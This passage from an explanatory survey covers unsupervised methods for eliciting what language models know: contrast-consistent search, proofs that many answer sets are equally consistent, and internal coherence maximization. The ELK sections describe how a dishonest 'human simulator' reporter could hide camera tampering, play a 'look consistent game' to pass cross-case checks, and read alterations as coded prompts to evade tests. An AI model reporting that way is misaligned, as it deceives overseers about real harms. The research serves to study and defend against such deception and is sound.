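For both T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS was more accurate in the middle of the network than in the final layers. If the probe had only been recovering the model's answer, it should have been most accurate in the final layers.

Another experiment used a version of DeBERTa that had only learned to fill in blanks. Burns and colleagues gave it Amazon product reviews with no blanks to fill and put the label in the middle of the text, so its prediction at the last token had little to do with the review. A classifier based on those predictions was right 71.6% of the time, while CCS was right 93.7% of the time. At least for sentiment, the probe found information that the output at that position mostly lacked.

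The choice of layer can make a large difference, and a researcher without labels may not know which one to use. Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of CCS varied strongly by layer. Their own newer method beat CCS on all three of their benchmarks.

Burns and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This makes it unlikely that the probes had learned only something specific to each dataset, such as which label was usually correct, and suggests that the models represented correct answers similarly across quite different tasks. Burns and colleagues did calculate new averages to subtract for each dataset, so a researcher who wants to use an old probe on a new task still needs a set of unlabelled contrast pairs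 from that task.

An accurate probe may still estimate probabilities poorly. Fry and colleagues applied CCS to UnifiedQA on a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The probe's readings were much more extreme in the encoder than in the decoder, which would normally indicate greater confidence, but its accuracy was only 52.3% in the encoder, compared with 97.8% in the decoder. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating the readings as probabilities. If they are right, a reading of 0.9 should not be taken as a credence of 0.9, even when the answer is correct.

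### What the consistency loss contributes

Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method on the same contrast pairs. After subtracting the averages, they took the difference between the two activation lists in each pair. They found the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component) and classified each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. This method doesn't use a consistency loss, but it scored 70.1%, only about one point less than CCS.

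The reason is that taking differences already rewards consistency. For any direction, let *a* be the reading of the "Yes" text and *b* the reading of the "No" text, before the sigmoid. The variance of their difference is

Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*).

The first two terms reward readings far from zero, much as the confidence loss does. The last term rewards opposite readings, as the consistency loss does, because the covariance is negative when one reading tends to be high while the other is low. Suppose that *a* and *b* each take the values 1 and −1 equally often. The variance of their difference is 4 if they are always opposite, 2 if they are unrelated, and 0 if they are always equal.

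Fry and colleagues compared CCS with several other ways of choosing a direction, using three models and five datasets. CCS averaged 71.1% and the top principal component 73.1%. They also designed a loss that pushes the two activations in a pair far apart along the chosen direction while keeping their midpoint close to zero. This scored 75.6%, but they had used labels to set the balance between these two aims. When they instead set the balance to imitate CCS as closely as possible, the score was 71.8%. They concluded that CCS succeeded mainly because of the contrast pairs rather than the exact form of the loss.

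Random directions averaged 63.9% in this comparison, so 50% is too low a baseline for judging these scores. This may be partly because the evaluation uses labels to decide which side counts as true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) mentions a finding by Roger that some random probes score highly only because of this step.

The methods also found quite different directions. Fry and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The top principal component was about as accurate as CCS, but its average similarity to the directions CCS found was only 0.17. Directions from separate runs of CCS had a similarity of 0.78 to one another.

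Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama 2 and a confidence loss that treats readings near 0 and near 1 alike. On five datasets where CCS scored 87% to 100%, the confidence loss alone scored 81% to 100%, and the consistency loss alone scored 60% to 70%.

A probe can satisfy the consistency loss by reading 0.5 for everything, either because all its weights are zero or because it uses a direction in which the activations don't vary at all. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both possibilities, but accuracy was still only between 58% and 74%, because there are many directions in which the activations vary very little. Along these directions, every reading is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to nearly 1 whatever the texts mean. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with a lot of variation.

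This helps only if truth is among the features that vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that a probe should look for *relative* consistency, meaning that the sum of the two readings should vary little compared with the readings themselves. In one version of their method, they look for the direction in which the covariance of *a* and *b* is most negative, which amounts to keeping only the last term of the formula above. They find this direction by solving an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that doesn't depend on random starting weights. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on where training started, while the new method scored 82%.

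Their results also show where the simple principal-component method fails. When they recorded activations at the full stop after the answer, this method scored 51% on statements about which country a city is in, while the new method scored 99%. The *second* principal component scored 97%, so truth was easy to read from the activations but was not what varied most in them. The same thing happened on two other datasets.

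The consistency requirement therefore added little in the original experiments, where truth was usually the main difference between the texts in a contrast pair. It matters more when another feature varies strongly, provided that feature does not also take opposite values within each pair. In a dataset of everyday causes and effects, whether the suggested event was pleasant or unpleasant did take opposite values within pairs. The top direction in Schouten and Bloem's method tracked this feature, and only the second direction predicted the right answer, with 70% accuracy.

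### From yes-or-no questions to rankings

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapts CCS to rank things, such as countries by size or product reviews by how favourable they are. Each pair of items gives a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Canada larger than China?", so eight items give 28 contrast pairs.

Answering these questions separately takes a lot of computation and can lead to contradictions. A model might rank Canada above China, China above Brazil, and Brazil above Canada. Stoehr and colleagues therefore also tried running each item through the model once and training a probe to give each item a single score, because a ranking sorted by score can't be circular.

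Stoehr and colleagues had to change the loss because two countries can be close in size, so their scores need not be at opposite ends of the scale. In one version, the scores of any two items must differ by at least a set margin, but either one may be higher. The version that worked best compares three items at a time and requires the third item's score to be closer to one of the first two than to the other, again by a margin. As in CCS, the probe doesn't learn which end of the scale is which, so they counted a perfectly reversed ranking as correct.

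On six datasets, the probes generally produced better rankings than prompting for DeBERTa and GPT-2, which each had just over 100 million parameters. The gap was narrower for a model with seven billion parameters, because it answered the prompts better and left the probes less room for improvement.

### Later uses and tests

Researchers have since used CCS and related probes for more than factual questions. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) uses unsupervised probes to find which of two texts a model would judge better. Across six datasets, the probes agreed with human judgements more often than calibrated prompting did, except in one test with a very small model. Probes trained with labels did even better.

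Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used CCS to study how 16 models represent harmful claims, such as stereotypes about women. They paired each harmful statement with a safe one, added "Yes" and "No" to both, and checked whether the probe treated the two statements as opposites. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For example, scores of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one give an index of 0.20, while scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give 0.77.

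In some of the pairs, the safe statement was the harmful one with "not" added. Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" to test whether the probe was reacting to the negation or just to an extra word. The scores got worse for models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that the negation mattered. But the statements in a pair differ in harmfulness as well as truth, so a clear separation shows that the model represents some difference between them, but not that it believes the safe one.

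CCS is also a baseline for detecting false answers in model-written text. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including summaries, computer code and maths. With a small Llama 3.2 model, CCS had an overall AUC of 0.57, while MIND, a newer detector that also reads activations and needs no human labels, reached 0.75. CCS did better on maths problems with Qwen3-8B, where both detectors scored about 0.73. CCS may have scored poorly overall because a summary or a program has no obvious opposite to pair it with.

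Even on yes-or-no questions, a probe that works well in one setting can fail in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3, a Google model. In 70 of the runs, the probe correctly classified at least 90% of a set of general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The researchers then put a long conversation before the questions. In one such conversation, the assistant praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

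After such conversations, many of the 70 probes did worse than guessing, even on the general questions. Gemma still answered 95% of those questions correctly, so here its outputs were a better guide to what it knew than CCS was. Probes that Lampinen and colleagues had fitted with labels largely kept working on the general questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic they often reversed too, classifying false answers as true. Gemma's stated answers changed in the same direction. It answered 77.8% of the questions about chakras correctly before the chakra conversation and none afterwards.

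## Why many different sets of answers are equally consistent

Contrast-consistent search chooses a probe by how consistent its answers are with one another. This identifies what a model knows only if other sets of answers are less consistent, but many are equally consistent. The simplest example is the set produced by reversing every answer.

### Which side means "true"

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every true text and 0.1 to every false one. The two values for each question add up to 1, so the consistency loss is 0. The confidence loss is 0.1², or 0.01, so the total loss is 0.01. A second probe that swaps the two values has the same total loss but answers every question wrongly.

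Every probe has such a mirror image. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant changes the sum *s* to −*s*, so the sigmoid gives 1 − *p* instead of *p*.

This is why Burns and colleagues had to score each probe twice, once with its answers as given and once with them reversed. They kept the higher accuracy, which required knowing the correct answers and meant that no probe could score below 50%. Choosing between the two versions takes very few labels. If a probe sorts 90% of questions correctly, one question with a known answer identifies the right version with probability 0.9, and a majority of three does so with probability 0.97. But this only helps if the probe separates true texts from false ones.

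### Two theorems about arbitrary features

In their 2023 paper on CCS, Farquhar and colleagues proved that many sets of answers besides mirror images are equally consistent. Their first theorem shows that for any rule that assigns yes or no to each question, there is a probe that has a loss of zero and answers every question as the rule does. The rule could depend on whether the question contains a number, or even on a coin toss for each question.

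The proof is by construction. If the rule assigns yes to a question, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text. If the rule assigns no, it gives 0 and 1. The two values always add to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe's answer depends on the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 1 when the rule assigns yes and 0 when it assigns no.

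This proof does not depend on which answers are true. Three questions have eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and all eight can reach a loss of zero, although only one is entirely correct. For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰.

A real probe can only approach a loss of zero, because the sigmoid never gives exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem covers probes with intermediate readings. Under this theorem, any probe can be altered to follow any rule on every question without changing its loss. Where the probe's answer already matches the rule, its readings stay the same. Where it doesn't, each of the two readings *r* becomes 1 − *r*.

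In this example, the original probe answers all three questions correctly. The altered one answers yes whenever the question contains a number:

| Question | Original readings, "Yes" and "No" | Original answer | Altered readings, "Yes" and "No" | Altered answer | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.1, 0.8 | No | 0.02 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | 0.8, 0.1 | Yes | 0.8, 0.1 | Yes | 0.02 |
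| Were the 1992 Olympics held on the moon? | 0.3, 0.9 | No | 0.7, 0.1 | Yes | 0.05 |

The loss stays the same when the two readings for a question, *a* and *b*, become 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. The consistency loss goes from (*a* + *b* − 1)² to (1 − *a* − *b*)², which is the same number. The confidence loss in this theorem is the square of the smallest of *a*, *b*, 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*, and the change only reorders these four numbers. The average that determines the answer goes from *m* to 1 − *m*, so the answer flips unless *m* is exactly 0.5.

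This confidence loss differs slightly from the one Burns and colleagues used, which considers only *a* and *b* and so favours low readings. If a probe has to give every text the same reading, the original loss is lowest at 0.4, while the symmetrised loss is lowest at both 0.4 and 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want the downward bias.

The bias doesn't favour true answers either. The total original loss for the three questions above falls from 0.20 to 0.09 when the alteration makes two of the answers wrong. A similar theorem holds for the original loss, since swapping *a* and *b* reverses an answer without changing either part of that loss.

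### Whether few other features are consistent

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems show only that such probes exist. The CCS probe is a weighted sum of activations, which may not be able to express a given rule. Even if it can, training may not find that rule.

For example, no CCS probe can answer yes to every question in the set it was fitted on. After the researcher subtracts the averages, the weighted sums for the "Yes" texts have the same average as those for the "No" texts, so the "Yes" sum can't be higher in every pair.

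The probe that training finds, out of those that remain, depends on the prompt, the training procedure and the model. Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these makes training more likely to find a probe for knowledge. They compare their result to a 2019 finding by Locatello and others that unsupervised learning seemingly can't identify the separate factors that produce a dataset.

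Burns and colleagues assumed only that few other features would be consistent, not that none would. The theorems don't refute this assumption, because they cover rules that no model represents, such as one based on a coin toss that took place after training. Whether the assumption is true depends on which features a model represents.

To be as consistent as truth, a feature must also reverse when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Whether a question contains a number stays the same for both answers, so the model would have to represent something stranger, such as whether the answer is "Yes" to a question with a number or "No" to a question without one. It's hard to see why a model would need this, although Farquhar and colleagues found that some CCS probes tracked a random word in the prompt.

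Agreement with a person's opinion reverses much more naturally. If Alice thinks a film review is positive, she agrees with the text ending in "positive" and disagrees with the text ending in "negative". Her agreement therefore takes opposite values within every pair, just as truth does.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns suggested in 2022 that there might be only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe would help a model predict internet text. They also cite Roger, who built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy.

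Nobody has counted the truth-like features in a large model, so the premise about their number remains uncertain. But even one strong alternative to the truth feature is enough to make a consistent answer ambiguous.

### Adding more logic

CCS tests only the negation rule. A stricter test could include combinations of statements. There are 16 ways to label A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" as true or false, and only four of them follow the rules for "and" and "or". Those four still allow A and B to both be true, both be false, or either one to be true without the other.

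Statements are logically independent if labelling some of them true or false never determines the labels of the others. With *k* independent statements, all 2*ᵏ* ways of labelling them are consistent. Ten statements therefore have 1,024 consistent labellings, and 20 have more than a million. Asking about combinations built with "not", "and" and "or" doesn't reduce the number, because each labelling already determines whether those combinations are true. If the answers are credences, infinitely many sets of answers are consistent, because any weighted average of consistent labellings obeys the rules of probability.

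The answers to many real questions constrain each other. For example, "22 + 59 = 81" and "22 + 59 = 237" can't both be true, so only three of the four ways to label them true or false are consistent. In special cases, such constraints can leave only one consistent labelling, but they usually leave several.

Burns and colleagues proposed using combinations of statements for the narrower task of deciding which group means "true". Suppose a probe puts "cats are mammals" and "the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon" in different groups. One statement must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. Whichever group contains the "and" statement should be the false group. This method needs no labels, as long as the model can process such combinations.

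It does, however, require knowing what "and" means. Here are the right labels and their mirror image:

| Statement | Right labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | True | False |
| The 1992 Olympics were held on the moon | False | True |
| The two statements joined by "and" | False | True |
| The two statements joined by "or" | True | False |

The reversed labels break the rule for "and", because the combined statement is labeled true although one of its parts is labeled false. But they would be consistent if "and" and "or" swapped meanings. This holds in general, because an "and" statement is true only if both parts are true. After swapping true and false, it is false only if both parts are false, which is how "or" behaves. Logicians call this De Morgan duality. "Not" behaves the same before and after the swap, so the negation rule in CCS could never have determined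 which side was true and which was false.

The proposal also assumes that "and" has its usual meaning, which is fairly safe because models learn the word from text in which people use it normally. A more serious limitation is that the proposal only works if the two groups are already right. A labelling can get both simple statements backwards, correctly derive the labels of their combinations from those wrong labels, and still obey every rule.

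### A reporter that imitates a human observer

Known answers can narrow the possibilities much faster than logic. Suppose 1,000 features pass every consistency test, and all but one have no connection to the truth. Each balanced question with a known answer should eliminate about half of the wrong features, so ten questions would leave about one wrong feature. But known answers can't eliminate a feature that tracks what well-informed people would believe, because that feature gives the right answer whenever people know it.

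Christiano and colleagues made this rival the central difficulty of their 2021 report. In their example of a diamond in a vault, the AI system has a predictor, which predicts the video, and a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The intended reporter is a *direct translator*, which finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.

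The alternative to the direct translator is a *human simulator*, which uses the planned actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and alters the camera so that nobody can tell, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Training on cases that people understand can't separate the two reporters. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. A preference for simpler reporters might not help either. For instance, if the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, translating its calculations into statements about diamonds could be more complicated than imitating a person.

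The human simulator can also pass the logical tests above. Its answers all come from a single picture in which the diamond is on its pedestal, nobody has stolen it and the camera works. A simulator of a real person might repeat that person's inconsistencies, which the tests could detect, but a simulator of an ideally careful person would not. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency properties won't solve the problem, because features that represent another agent's beliefs will have those properties too.

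*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that the human simulator is one of many reporters that could fit all the training answers. Others could answer more questions correctly than a human simulator but fewer than a direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of how such a reporter could arise. Suppose the person who supplies the labels also operates the vault, and tries to fool an observer by using one of 100 software vulnerabilities. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer will miss some of these tricks and lose accuracy, but one that imitates an observer who checks for all 100 vulnerabilities will fit the labels. The second reporter could still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

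### Consistency checks across different cases

A reporter's answers about one case may be perfectly consistent but form a suspicious pattern across many cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for two cases with nearly identical actions and videos, where the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it may be a human simulator.

They also describe a more subtle pattern. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault's defences stop him. Some plans include an innocent-looking pattern of computer memory access that helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor represents this effect, so given such a plan, it puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the defences work at 1%. A person who doesn't understand the effect would put both at 1%.

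In 1,000 cases with this access pattern, the diamond will look safe in about 500. Each time, the person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. A human simulator would therefore report tampering in about 250 cases and a successful defence in about 250, but hardly ever both. If the two events were unrelated, it should report both in about 60 cases. The direct translator would report tampering in 490 cases, a successful defence in 10, and both in about five, as expected for unrelated events. A check could therefore penalise a reporter if two events that should be unrelated almost never coincide in its answers.

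A more elaborate reporter could pass this check. It could start with the human simulator's answers, search for suspicious correlations, and change some answers to cancel them while still matching the videos. Christiano and colleagues call this playing the "look consistent game". They suspect there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency checks would determine the truth on their own. Choosing between several consistent sets of answers seems to require something more, such as a preference for simple models that have worked in the past.

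A penalty on computation may not be enough to favour the direct translator over a cheating reporter. Cheating might take more computation than honesty, because the cheating reporter must detect where human expectations go wrong to know which correlations to cancel. Running a huge predictor many times to find these errors would take a lot of computation. But if the predictor were a trillion times larger than the human's model of the world, a model only twice as large as the human's could reveal many of the errors with far less computation.

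This smaller model would miss other errors, so the reporter would still fail some checks, but the savings in computation could outweigh the penalty. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some check may exist that gives honest reporters a large advantage.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) discusses a suggestion from some contest entrants that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a robber raises a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator's answers barely change.

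To use this check, developers need a way to measure how much the world has changed, and the predictor's activations may not provide one. For example, if the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" changes only one word but can make the sentence describe a very different world.

Another proposal was to alter the predictor's internal state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later calculations, and check whether the other answers change sensibly. For example, if the reporter now answers that the diamond is missing, it shouldn't also answer that the diamond is on the pedestal. But a reporter could monitor one part of the predictor for alterations and treat any alteration as a coded description of an imaginary situation. It could then answer as a person would about that situation, and its answers would pass every consistency test.

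Consistency also does little to constrain answers about facts unrelated to the observations. A reporter could invent events on the far side of the moon without contradicting any of its answers about the vault. Developers can avoid such questions, but the Alignment Research Center notes that the reporter has the same freedom in cases that matter. When tampering is plausible, the observations may not show whether it happened.

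Training several reporters and requiring them to agree doesn't solve the problem either. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree with one another, and the requirement will favour them over any direct translator. Christiano and colleagues suggest instead treating a plan as unsafe if even one reporter detects tampering, since a reporter that fails in a new situation is most likely to give the reassuring answer a human would give. This still requires at least one reporter that detects the problem, and it stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms.

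All these counterexamples describe what could happen in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it would fail, so the counterexamples don't show that real models learn to cheat in these ways.

Christiano and colleagues were most interested in the idea of examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. The predictor might have one internal unit for the diamond's presence at each time and a strong connection between the two units. A direct translator's answers would be consistent because it reads them from calculations that are already linked in the right way, while a human simulator's would be consistent because it searches for a story that fits the video.

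Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition of a "reason" for consistency. But if a reporter's calculations include a search for consistent answers, that search is enough to explain why its answers are consistent, so their consistency is only weak evidence that they are true.

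## Internal coherence maximization: choosing labels that predict one another

Many sets of answers can be equally consistent, so a search for consistent answers needs another way to choose among them. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), developed by Wen and colleagues, uses mutual predictability, which is how well a base model can infer each label from the others. ICM therefore favours labels that all follow one idea the model has learned. Its definition of coherence combines mutual predictability with a few simple rules of logic.

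Unlike CCS, ICM doesn't read the model's activations. It uses only the probabilities that the model gives to the words "True" and "False".

### How ICM scores a set of labels

Suppose a researcher has a list of claims and a trial label for each one. To measure how predictable a label is, the researcher writes all the other claims and their labels in a prompt, adds the claim in question, and records the probability that the model gives to its trial label. After doing this for every claim, the researcher adds up the logarithms:

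*P*(*D*) = Σ ln *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled claims)

Here *D* is the labelled list, *xᵢ* is a claim and *yᵢ* is its label. The sum is zero if the model is certain of every label, and it becomes more negative as the labels become harder to predict. The full score subtracts the number of contradictions, *I*(*D*):

*U*(*D*) = *αP*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

The constant *α* sets how much predictability counts compared with contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with 50, and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is rejecting too many labels.

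They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing the checks without doing what the program is meant to do. Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4, so only four of the 16 possible labellings are allowed. According to Wen and colleagues, the labelling False, True, False, True scores highly because claims 2 and 4 both fit the model's understanding of harmlessness, and each therefore helps predict the other.

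They give no probabilities for this example, but made-up ones show how the score works. For simplicity, suppose that all four labels in a row are equally predictable:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | *P*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) | Score with *α* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
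| False, True, True, False | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The second row reverses the labels in the first. CCS can't distinguish a set of labels from its reverse, but ICM can, because the model has learned what "harmless" and "True" mean, so the reversed labels are harder for it to predict.

The last row contains two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice. The row still gets the best score because identical labels are so easy to predict that this outweighs the penalty. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

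### How the search works

A list of 2,000 claims has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM instead builds up a labelling step by step:

1. Choose eight claims at random and label them at random.
2. Choose another claim, which may or may not have a label already, and give it the label that the model finds likelier given all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the best score.
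4. Compare the new score with the old one. If it is higher, keep the change. If it is lower, keep the change only some of the time.
5. Return to step 2.

The search sometimes keeps a worse labelling because a better one may be several changes away. It borrows this idea from simulated annealing, a search technique named after the slow cooling of metal. If a change lowers the score, the search keeps it with probability e^(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept on the first step, 33% after 100 steps, and 21% after 1,000.

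If the search has already labelled several related claims wrongly, a new correct label will contradict them and might lower the score. Repairing contradictions before comparing scores gives the search a chance to change the old labels, so it is less likely to reject the new one.

The number of random labels at the start also matters. With none, the model has no examples of the task and labels claims little better than chance. When Wen and colleagues started with a random label on every claim, the search often got stuck in a poor labelling.

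After the search, the researcher can put the labelled claims in a prompt as examples or train the model further on them, which is called fine-tuning. Either way, the researcher judges the result by how accurately the model then labels new claims.

### Results against correct labels and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Meta's Llama 3.1 models. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the model judged whether proposed answers were correct. For Alpaca, it judged which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, it judged which of two blog posts a man had written.

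They compared ICM's labels with golden labels, which are a benchmark's reference answers, and with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows accuracy on new items:

| Task | Golden labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | Not reported |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

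ICM came within about one percentage point of golden labels on the first three tasks. CCS did much worse, even though Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its best layer and decide which side meant "true".

The Alpaca comparison uses ordinary human labels, which are noisier. One person judged each training pair, while a majority vote of four people decided the test answers. ICM's 2.5-point lead therefore means that its labels predicted the majority's preferences better than one person's judgements did.

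These results at first looked "too good to be true" to Wen and colleagues. To make sure they had not accidentally trained on the correct labels, they reran ICM on a file without those labels. One of the researchers also reproduced the findings with separate code on a base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Consistent people and the poems about the sun

The author-gender task compared ICM with five human annotators, using the genders that bloggers had reported for themselves as the golden labels. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, since no annotator judged both that a man was more likely to have written post A than post B and the reverse. But they were right only 60% of the time on the test items and 53.8% on the training items, when guessing would give 50%. Llama had apparently learned patterns in how men and women write that the annotators did not notice.

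Another task showed a limit of the method. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that contains the word "sun", and made pairs of poems in which only one contained it. They asked Llama only which poem was better. ICM's labels led to accuracy no better than random guessing.

The intended labels in this test are perfectly consistent and follow a rule that a person could easily learn from examples, but the rule is unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning those that stand out in its predictions.

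### Training a chat assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used their approach to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They first trained a reward model, which scores responses so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones, on 5,000 pairs of responses that the base model had labelled. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on high-quality human labels of the kind Anthropic uses in its products. They then trained one assistant with each reward model.

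A third reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally overall. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. This is evidence that the approach can work outside small benchmarks, although the final scores came from another model rather than from people.

The reward models did less well when tested directly. The Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66%. Wen and colleagues explain that an unsupervised method can't go beyond the abilities a model already has, whereas good labels can teach it something new.

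The assistant experiment used a faster variant of ICM. The model first labels every item without examples. The researcher then divides the items into groups, fine-tunes the model on all but one group, and uses it to relabel the group left out. If two labels contradict each other, the one the model is more confident in takes precedence. This variant uses neither random starting labels nor simulated annealing, so neither is necessary for the assistant result.

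### Which parts of the method matter

In one ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method, Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Llama did substantially better with ICM's labels as examples. Random errors hide the pattern in a set of labels, while ICM's errors probably follow the model's own concept of the task and leave the pattern easier to learn.

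Starting the search with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, because later steps could correct them. Removing the logical rules also lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always made the search end with the same label on every item. Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the most important part of the method and that the rules mainly prevented such uniform labeling.

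In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this conclusion by leaving out the explicit search for mutual predictability. They measured how far each simpler method closed the gap between an unaided model and one given golden labels. For example, if the unaided model scores 50% and golden labels raise this to 70%, a method that scores 66% closes 80% of the gap.

| Method | Gap closed with examples in a prompt | Gap closed with fine-tuning |
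|---|---|---|
| A few examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels help because the examples still show the model the task and the answer format. On Alpaca, one example with a random label did almost as well as several with correct labels. Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with 16 correct ones.

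Bootstrapping means using the model's earlier answers as examples for its later ones. Shrivastava and colleagues first asked the model to label some claims without examples. They put eight of these labels in the prompts for a second batch, then put 128 labels from the second batch in the final prompts. Between rounds, they changed labels that broke the logical rules. Choosing only the model's most confident answers as examples made little further difference.

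These results show that most of the gain on these tasks does not require ICM's compute-intensive search. Mutual predictability may still be useful. Each bootstrapped label depends on the labels before it, so the procedure may make the whole set more mutually predictable without calculating the score.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a probe inspired by mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as CCS. They think both work by pushing the readings for true and false texts far apart. ICM's large advantage over CCS may therefore come more from showing the model examples and letting it use what the words mean than from a better measure of coherence.

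### Larger datasets and failed reproductions

Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training items per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full training sets, with about 30,000 items, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about ten points. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. With that many correct labels, fine-tuning probably teaches the model new things, while an unsupervised method can only bring out what the model already knows. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on the full training sets.

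They could not reproduce the original ICM results either. With the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On author gender, it rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels, as it does when training on majority votes.

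Such problems are harder to investigate because ICM requires so much computation. Every step recalculates the predictability of all the labels so far. Even if each item takes only one step, labelling 256 items requires about 33,000 runs of the model, and labelling 2,560 requires about 3.3 million. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four powerful processors to label 256 items with ICM, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

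They also found a small flaw in the original prompts, which ended with an extra space. In Llama's training text, numbers most often follow such a space, so the model tended to predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space slightly improved the unaided model and helped more when the prompt included examples with random labels. Some of the original baselines were therefore probably too low, and ICM's scores may have been too.

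### How correct labels leaked into TruthfulQA

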